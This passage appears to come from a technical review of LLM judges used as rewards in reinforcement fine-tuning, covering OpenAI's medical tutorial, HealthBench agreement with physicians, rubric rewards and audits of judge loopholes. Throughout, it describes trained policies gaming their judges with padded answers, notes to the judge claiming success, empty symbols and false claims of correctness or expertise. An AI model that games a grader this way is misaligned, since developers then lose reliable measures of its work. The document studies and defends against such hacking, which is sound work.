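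Padding also lets the model hedge between answers. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to the reference being "aspirin" and 40% to "nitroglycerin". Answering "aspirin" scores 0.60 on average, while naming both drugs scores 0.85 whichever one is right. The short answer scores higher on average only if its probability of matching the reference word for word is above 85%. In the first baseline run, just 16 of 100 answers matched word for word.

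Each added phrase is another chance to earn credit, and the rubric deducts nothing for extra or wrong content. The penalty of 0.10 applies only when the answer as a whole is unrelated. The judge also received only the reference answer and the policy's answer, not the question or the instruction to give one phrase, so it could not detect that a treatment plan violated that instruction.

Before training, OpenAI had tested this judge by asking o3 whether better answers got higher scores. *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation for judges, recommends a similar test in which experts rank several answers and the developer checks that the judge ranks them in the same order. Such a test can only find loopholes that appear in the ranked answers. OpenAI's test used the untrained model's answers, but the worst padding appeared during training.

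### The second judge

OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 as the judge and rewrote its prompt, using answers from both the untrained model and the model that had learned to pad. The new prompt tells the judge to place each answer at one of six levels of clinical similarity:

| Level | Relation to the reference | Clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same concept with a harmless difference in a modifier | 0.85 |
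| 3 | Same disease or drug family, wrong subtype | 0.45 |
| 4 | Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| 5 | Some overlap in mechanism | 0.10 |
| 6 | Unrelated | 0 |

The total is 0.9 times the clinical score plus 0.1 times the similarity of the two strings, minus 0.05 if the answer omits an important adjective. Answers at level 6 get zero. The prompt also includes seven worked examples that contrast near misses with correct answers. Crohn disease, for instance, scores 0.308 against a reference of ulcerative colitis.

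Because the judge picks a single level, credits no longer accumulate. "Aspirin" still scores 1.00. If the judge puts the padded answer at level 2, that answer scores about 0.78, which is now less than the correct synonym gets. But a model that gives "aspirin" a 60% chance of being correct still scores higher on average by naming both drugs, unless the judge puts such lists at a low level without being instructed to. The published prompt has no rule about extra content, and none of its seven examples shows a padded answer.

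The prompt is also inconsistent. It lists "acute" among the adjectives whose omission lowers the score by 0.05, but in its example, "pancreatitis" scores 0.843 against "acute pancreatitis" with no deduction. The prompt also relies on a language model to estimate string similarity, which a program could calculate exactly.

OpenAI trained again from the original o4-mini, so the new policy did not inherit the old one's learned behavior, but some padding returned. Where the reference was "acute rheumatic fever", the model answered "acute rheumatic fever due to group a streptococcal pharyngitis mediated by type ii hypersensitivity". It might help to show the judge the original instruction and have it first check that the answer names only one thing. A strict word limit would be cruder, because one of the reference answers is 15 words long.

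### Other ways to repair a judge

Padding also occurs without GPT-4.1. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from rules.

Other projects have closed a loophole by naming it in the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow complicated instructions, and the model began writing "all instructions are followed" for the judge to read. *AdvancedIF* then added two criteria to every rubric so that the judge would look for such tricks, which solved the problem in those experiments.

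Another option is to make the judge quote the text that meets each criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge revised in this way after policies earned credit by claiming to be correct. A further check removes credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. Even without that check, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the new judge regraded existing answers. At one checkpoint, the old judge had given full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of the prompts.

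A developer could instead switch to a stronger judge, but this fixes only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with two judges. At intervals, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

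Even when the stronger judge supplied the reward, models that compared the answers without a rubric rated the untrained model's higher. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, since they mostly rewarded the presence of particular content. OpenAI's first rubric had the same weakness, so a better model applying it as written would probably have rewarded padding too.

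### What a gain of 0.05 supports

OpenAI ran the final comparison on the 100 test questions with the second judge:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

The gain is 0.053, and all three runs of the trained model beat all three runs of the untrained one, so chance variation in the models' answers is unlikely to explain the gap on these questions. But the gap might have been smaller on a different set of 100 questions. Repeated runs cannot reveal this source of error because they all use the same questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

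*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for the standard error of an average score and of the difference between two averages. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the scores here had a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1, each model's average would have a standard error of 0.035. If the two averages are treated as independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.049 ($\sqrt{0.035^2 + 0.035^2}$). The 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from about −0.04 to 0.15, which includes zero.

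That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then computes the standard error from those differences. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for both models. The result depends on how the gain is spread across questions, as two invented cases show. In both, training changes some scores by 0.55, roughly the difference between a wrong subtype and the right diagnosis.

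| Questions improved | Questions worsened | Unchanged | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 80 | 0.055 | 0.008 to 0.102 |
| 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.055 | −0.003 to 0.113 |

The average gain is the same, but only the first interval excludes zero. OpenAI could have made this comparison, since its code saved the score for every question, but the tutorial reports only averages. The usual intervals are also slightly too narrow for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of pass/fail scores in which nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The gain is probably real on questions like these, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.1.

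The larger doubt is whether higher-scoring answers are medically better. The judge that measured the gain also supplied the training reward, and no clinician checked its scores. OpenAI used o3 in place of experts when it developed both judges, though it acknowledges that expert review is essential. It also tracked each training run on the same 100 test questions that it later used for the final comparison. Developers who make choices after seeing test scores tend to favour versions that happen to do well on those questions.

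Some of the tutorial's evidence suggests otherwise. It lists several of the trained model's errors as if the second judge had scored them, but the scores look like they came from string matching. "Carotid duplex ultrasound" gets 0.5525 against "carotid doppler", which is exactly 0.85 × 0.65, and another score has 16 decimal places, although the judge has to round to three. The histogram of scores seems to have the same problem. If its ten bars span the range from 0 to 1, the trained model's average cannot be above 0.62, but the judge gave that run 0.72.

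Averages estimated from the midpoint of each bar are about 0.60 before training and 0.57 after. The histogram probably shows no improvement in the string-matching score, though OpenAI reads it as a sign of "stronger medical reasoning". Elsewhere in the tutorial, OpenAI says that this score did not improve much and that it expected this. String matching is a poor measure of medical accuracy, so the result does not rule out a real gain, but the only evidence for one is the training judge's scores.

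### Designing a baseline

The project suggests five practices for measuring a model before training.

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the end. Developers need a separate validation set for watching the run and choosing a checkpoint, especially as OpenAI's service keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. Miller's formula gives the size of test set needed. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a true gain of 0.05 four times out of five takes about 280 questions. OpenAI had almost 9,000 suitable questions left over.

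2. Run each model several times on every question and keep the individual scores. The spread within a question shows whether training has anything to work with. Averaging the runs also makes the later comparison more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

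3. Try to get the same gain without training. OpenAI says that changing the prompt did not help much, but gives no figures. An automated search might have done better: *GEPA* (2025) presents a method that rewrites prompts in response to a model's mistakes, and it outperformed GRPO runs of 24,000 rollouts. The trained o4-mini also used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, up from 424. OpenAI ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so some of the gain might have been available by choosing a higher setting.

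4. Include a stronger model for reference. If it does much better, the task has room for improvement. If it fails on the same questions, the reference answers may be wrong. OpenAI found that o3 and the trained model sometimes both scored zero on the same question, and it recommends having an expert relabel doubtful cases before spending more on training.

5. Choose a second measure that plays no part in the reward, and record the untrained model's result on it. Expert ratings are the obvious choice, since OpenAI's documentation notes that a model which has hacked its judge will score well with the judge and badly with experts. Independent exams can also help. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from the same dataset, with GPT-4o judging only whether each answer was correct, and tested it on separate medical and biology benchmarks. Its average there rose from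 59.8% before reinforcement learning to 63.9% after.

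## HealthBench: checking a judge against physicians and training on their criteria

In its medical tutorial, OpenAI checked the judge against a stronger model instead of clinicians. It used a better check for HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, which it released the same month. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, and OpenAI compared the judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts. It also published those physicians' verdicts, which other researchers have used to test newer judges and dispute what the original comparison showed.

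### From criteria to a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test from the UK AI Security Institute. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, assigning positive points to things a good answer does and negative points to things it should avoid. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) puts the total at 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

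The judge (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version) reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as met or not met. If criterion $k$ is worth $p_k$ points, and $a_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k p_k a_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k > 0} p_k}$$

In the guide's example, a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin but fears needles and low blood sugar. The table applies the example's six criteria to three possible answers.

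| Criterion | Points | Complete and accurate | Complete, with an invented fact | Accurate but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains safety monitoring | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
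| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 22/22 = 1.00 | 14/22 = 0.64 | 12/22 = 0.55 |

The answer with an invented fact scores higher than the accurate but incomplete one, because its two extra topics earn 10 points and the invention loses only 8. A policy trained on this rubric would therefore earn more reward by covering more topics, even at some risk of inventing facts.

HealthBench as a whole seems to lean the same way, with 39% of its criteria covering completeness and 33% covering accuracy. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared two small models under three prompts. One model scored higher on HealthBench questions with every prompt, but on 312 separate clinical cases it gave 4, 11 and 15 dangerous answers, while the other gave 0, 1 and 0. Language models identified these dangerous answers, and no clinician confirmed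 them. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases from clinicians and adjusts scores for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, length can influence automated scoring.

### How the judge compared with physicians

OpenAI checked the judge on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer is free of factual errors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Each case usually received two verdicts. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

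OpenAI measured the judge's agreement with physicians using macro F1. For each verdict ("met" and "not met"), F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that physicians agreed with, and the share of the physicians' uses that the judge matched. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", giving a macro F1 of 0.43.

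GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. The judge agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes, which include emergencies and uncertainty. It never ranked in the bottom third of physicians, according to the summary in *Health-SCORE* (2026).

Newer judges scored above physicians in one study and below them in another. On the same set of verdicts, *MeditronFO* (2026) measured 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. On 52 of the conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) measured 0.667 to 0.674 for its judges and 0.728 for physicians. Judges also differ in strictness. *MeditronFO* found Gemma stricter than GPT-4.1 on the 34 shared criteria and more lenient on those written for a single conversation. No constant correction can remove such a difference, so a developer should use the same judge for every checkpoint in a comparison.

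### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict, is easier to understand than macro F1 but can be badly misleading. *MAM-AI* tested several judges on 6,853 of the HealthBench cases. The table covers those on which the physicians agreed, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Cohen's kappa |
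|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 3.7% | 55.4% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 16.0% | 32.1% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 29.9% | 18.1% | 0.32 |

A "judge" that never reads the answer agrees with physicians more often than GPT-5 does. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

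Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave "met" verdicts at random but at its overall rate. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. The physicians marked 85.2% of these cases as met and the useless judge marks all of them, so $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.852 and kappa is 0.

The useless judge scores poorly on kappa, but Llama-4 Maverick still scores higher than GPT-5 despite accepting three times as many bad answers. The false-positive rate probably matters more than kappa for training, because a policy can learn to produce the bad answers that a judge accepts.

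GPT-4.1 looks worse by this measure. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) counted its verdicts on the 5,105 cases about factual accuracy, each also judged by two physicians.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both physicians: accurate | Physicians split | Both physicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

These counts give raw agreement of 78.5% between the judge and a physician, and 75.4% between two physicians. But of the 451 answers that both physicians judged inaccurate, GPT-4.1 accepted 246 (55%). When one physician found an answer inaccurate, the other agreed only 42% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed 29% of the time. The judge was more lenient than a physician, but it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other because most answers were accurate.

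On these cases, kappa is about 0.24 between the judge and a physician and 0.26 between two physicians. These values are low partly because inaccurate answers are rare, which is why *EvidenceAgentBench* reports other measures alongside kappa. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of cases, almost the same as here, but their kappa was 0.51. Their verdicts were more evenly split, so chance agreement was only about 50%. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

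Kaul and Khurshid's more basic objection is that agreement with physicians isn't accuracy. The counts are consistent with GPT-4.1 being anywhere from 66.2% accurate, if it was wrong in every case where the three did not all agree, to 100% accurate, if it was right in every dispute. Kaul and Khurshid would like benchmarks to use patients' outcomes, which would settle some questions about treatment but not whether an answer was clear or kind.

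Selecting physicians more carefully would probably not remove the disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation left out relevant information, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Filling in missing details before physicians judge the answers might help a little, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variance.

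### Graded scores and rankings

Many judges give graded scores and many datasets have more than two raters, so developers also use Krippendorff's alpha. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The usual version for numerical scores squares the differences, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha also allows for missing ratings, which would suit HealthBench, where each physician judged only some of the cases.

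Rank agreement, usually measured by Spearman's correlation, measures only whether two raters put answers in the same order. A judge that scores every answer one point too high never matches the experts exactly but has a perfect rank correlation of 1. Rank agreement is closer than exact agreement to what matters for GRPO, because a constant error within a group doesn't affect training.

Developers should measure rank agreement separately for each prompt. Suppose experts score two answers to an easy question 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question 2 and 3. A judge scores the same answers 9 and 8, then 3 and 2. The rank correlation across all four answers is 0.6, which seems good, but only because the judge scores both answers to the easy question higher than both answers to the hard one. Within each question, the judge reverses the experts' order, so every advantage would have the wrong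 sign.

Good results on someone else's data are also weak evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a benchmark based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and 20th on one based on objectively correct answers. Two other judges gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a comparison, but strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

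### Training on rubrics

HealthBench uses its criteria to evaluate finished models, but criteria like these can also supply the reward during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria, each classed as essential, important, optional or pitfall. The policy generated 16 rollouts per prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the weights.

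The experiments compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall and doesn't require the developer to choose weights, but explicit aggregation shows which criteria an answer failed.

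Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls positively, for example as avoiding misinformation, whereas HealthBench subtracts points for a fault. Under GRPO the two designs are equivalent if the wording doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. Rewording both negative criteria in the insulin example raises the scores from 0.64 and 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.69. The gaps between all scores for the prompt shrink by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same.

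The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In a separate experiment that shows where such gains come from, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using implicit aggregation for all the rubric methods.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
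|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. The physicians' criteria did no better than those a model wrote from a reference. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of about 0.019 on 250 conversations, which implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If that holds here, the difference between two models on 1,000 conversations has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. The 4.2-point gain exceeds this margin, but the 1.1-point gap between the last two rows does not.

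Removing the pitfall criteria, which are meant to discourage harmful content, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to anticipate the faults that matter. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the final tests, so some of the gain may come from answers it wrongly accepts, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with it. But Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubric training improved accuracy by up to 7%, again in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions scored using an answer key rather than a judge's opinion of quality.

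More recent work tries to make the tests more independent. *Health-SCORE* trained models with its own general rubrics but tested the models on physician-written criteria, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This shows whether the gains carry over to other criteria, but not whether a physician would agree with the judge's verdicts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which combining rubric rewards with program-checked rewards worked better than using either alone. Other researchers have planted a bias in the judge and trained on HealthBench to study reward hacking directly.

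### One criterion without the others

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Conversational Reasoning with the OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 21 May 2025) is the company's own small example of training for HealthBench. The chosen criterion was seeking additional context, which models often fail to do. GPT-4.1 had met it in only 9 of 53 cases. OpenAI had GPT-5 write 20 short questions about minor matters such as exercise, and used 12 for training, four for validation and four for testing. The policy and the judge were both o4-mini.

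The judge's prompt rewards concise replies that ask for the most useful missing information, and nothing in it rewards answering the user. In its two worked examples, a reply that only asks questions about a trip to Japan scores 1.0, and a complete itinerary scores 0.

The original model answered all four test questions, but the trained model replied to each with only a list of five to seven questions. When one user asked whether the need for a protein shake right after a workout is a myth, the original model explained that the timing matters little, while the trained model replied with questions about goals, workouts, meals, protein intake and dietary restrictions. OpenAI presents this as the intended result and reports no scores.

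In HealthBench, other criteria for the same conversation would usually reward useful content, so a reply made up of questions would lose points. OpenAI removed that balance by training on one criterion alone. It also picked a kind of criterion that is hard to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context, the highest rate of any group.

### A judge tuned on 15 cases

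Developers often improve a judge by comparing its scores with experts' scores and rewriting its prompt to remove the mismatches. The prompt may then fit those examples but few others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 repositories, the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched on 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If it still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

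Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since a random 15 of the 54 repositories would include 12 or more of the 28 matches only about 1% of the time. Overfitting may not fully explain it either. Senior engineers scored the 15 repositories, but a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some mismatches among those 39 may come from wrong labels.

Fifteen cases would have been too few even without tuning. The exact 95% confidence interval for 12 matches out of 15 runs from 52% to 96%, so the judge could be poor or excellent. Tuning makes the figure even less reliable, because the developer keeps whichever prompt scores best. If a developer tried 20 prompts that each had a true agreement rate of 52%, and their results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one matched 12 or more of the 15 cases.

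The judge therefore needs its own held-out set, separate from the examples in its prompt and from those used to revise it. Developers should split the data by conversation to keep criteria about the same answer together. They should also use the held-out set sparingly. Wahi tested six versions of the judge on all 54 repositories, and the best reached 51.9% agreement, which may be slightly too high because it was selected on the same data. Four of the revisions changed the rubric or added checking steps and did not raise agreement above the original 46.3%. The gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score.

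With 80% agreement on 100 fresh cases, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%, and on 400 cases to between 76% and 84%. Estimating the false-positive rate takes more data, because it depends only on the bad answers. If 15% of answers are bad, a set of 100 contains only 15 of them, and the developer has Wahi's problem again. Deliberately adding bad answers takes less work than labelling hundreds of good ones.

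Results on larger held-out sets can also contradict assumptions about which judge to use. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, tested judges on 82,500 held-out decisions. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained for the task reached an average macro F1 of 0.826 against two groups of physicians, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. But a held-out set tests the judge only on the kinds of answers it contains, and the policy's answers change during training. Agreement scores have also failed to predict the results of full training runs.

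## Auditing a judge for loopholes before training

During training, a policy can produce answers that no expert would bother to grade, such as a single punctuation mark, and some judges accept them. A developer can look for these loopholes before training by giving the judge deliberately bad answers and counting how many it accepts.

### Judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from the team's own failed training run, in which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question and the reference answer each time but marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

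They then gave ten empty answers to a range of judges, using questions from five datasets. The answers were blank spaces, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases in several languages, so a reliable judge would have rejected them all.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
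| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer, and neither were judges that reasoned first. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before each verdict and took a majority vote of five, its false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's answer. Consistent with this explanation, hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its false-positive rate on the arithmetic questions from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

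Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust judge. They added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on this mixture, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for a judge trained on the original 160,000 answers alone, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The added sentences mainly helped with the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only on fixed answers and never used it to train a policy.

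### Exposure

A judge can fail such tests and still cause no trouble in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with two related judges, each of which ruled only on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The other was the same model fine-tuned to check answers, which made it more accurate.

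With the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to reply with single symbols or gibberish. The original judge had a similar weakness, but the policy never exploited it. That judge accepted empty symbols in 24% of tests, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

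Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes tries it and the judge rewards it. They define the exposure of a pattern as

$$E = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern (its propensity), and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. Exposure is therefore the number of bad answers of that kind that the judge can be expected to reward in each step at the start of training.

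The table shows two patterns from one of their runs, which used 256 rollouts per step.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Number per step | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be correct, without working | 0.59% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Claims to be correct, citing special expertise | 2.13% | 5.5 | 61% | 3.3 |

The policy exploited the second pattern, starting at step 60. It produced that pattern more than three times as often as the first, although an audit of the judge alone would rank the first as more dangerous.

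### Testing exposure with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The policy produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

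They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The rates rotated across three versions of the policy, so every pattern had each rate once. This kept the policy's habits independent of the judge's weaknesses, which let them separate the two effects.

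The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each trained the three versions on easy and on hard prompts (24 runs), and the other three did so on hard prompts only (nine runs). The other three runs were controls with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps with the judge as the only source of reward, while a separate program checked the answers against the key. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

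The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. Its last column gives the probability that a predictor scores an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in the 24 runs with the first four judges. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked top | Exploited pattern scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
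| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate does well in the last column, probably because it rules out the many patterns that a judge almost never accepts. It is much worse at predicting which of the remaining patterns the policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

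Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure began to be exploited in about half as many steps. This fits the idea that a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before exploitation begins, although that number varied from 234 to 804.

The 12 runs are weaker evidence than they seem because they started from only three fine-tuned policies, and runs that started from the same policy shared its tendencies.

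### The more accurate judge did worse

Lyu and colleagues included the two related judges from the earlier study. The fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

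This may explain the puzzle, since the policy usually produced the patterns that exploit the original judge's flaws too rarely for them to matter. We can't tell whether the same was true in the earlier runs, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how often their policy produced each pattern. Fine-tuning also may not be the only cause of the extra false positives. In both studies, the fine-tuned judge saw the question and the original did not, and Zhao and colleagues found that showing the question can greatly increase false positives in mathematics.

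### Masked patterns and planted pairs

Lyu and colleagues then predicted the results of ten more runs before starting them. In four, they repeated an earlier run but used a rule to reject one pattern automatically, as a developer might after finding a loophole. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure came first in three of the four runs, and the one with the highest false-positive rate came first in none. Blocking the pattern that had come first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy found another.

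Lyu and colleagues designed the other six runs to address an objection to the main experiment, in which planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Each of these runs had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. In four runs the pattern with the lower false-positive rate had the higher exposure, and in the other two the rarer pattern did.

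In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first. Exploitation also began within the predicted window each time, though at only 62% to 73% of the central estimate. These were fairly clear-cut cases, because Lyu and colleagues required the top exposure to be at least 1.3 times the next highest and dropped one planned pair whose prediction was too uncertain. The runs therefore provide little evidence about near ties.

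### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No pattern spread on easy prompts, which the untrained policy had solved five to seven times, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4, almost five times the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern (1.92).

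GRPO's comparison within groups may explain this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted the patterns themselves equally often on hard and easy prompts.

The rejected attempts matter too. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers to a prompt, the average advantage of a pattern is roughly

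$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of 0.98 on hard prompts with $q = 0.21$, so training strongly favours it. On easy prompts with $q = 0.64$, its average advantage is −0.06, because the judge accepts it slightly less often than a typical answer. Weighting the average advantage by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974), mainly because it gave lower scores to the patterns that failed to spread on easy prompts.

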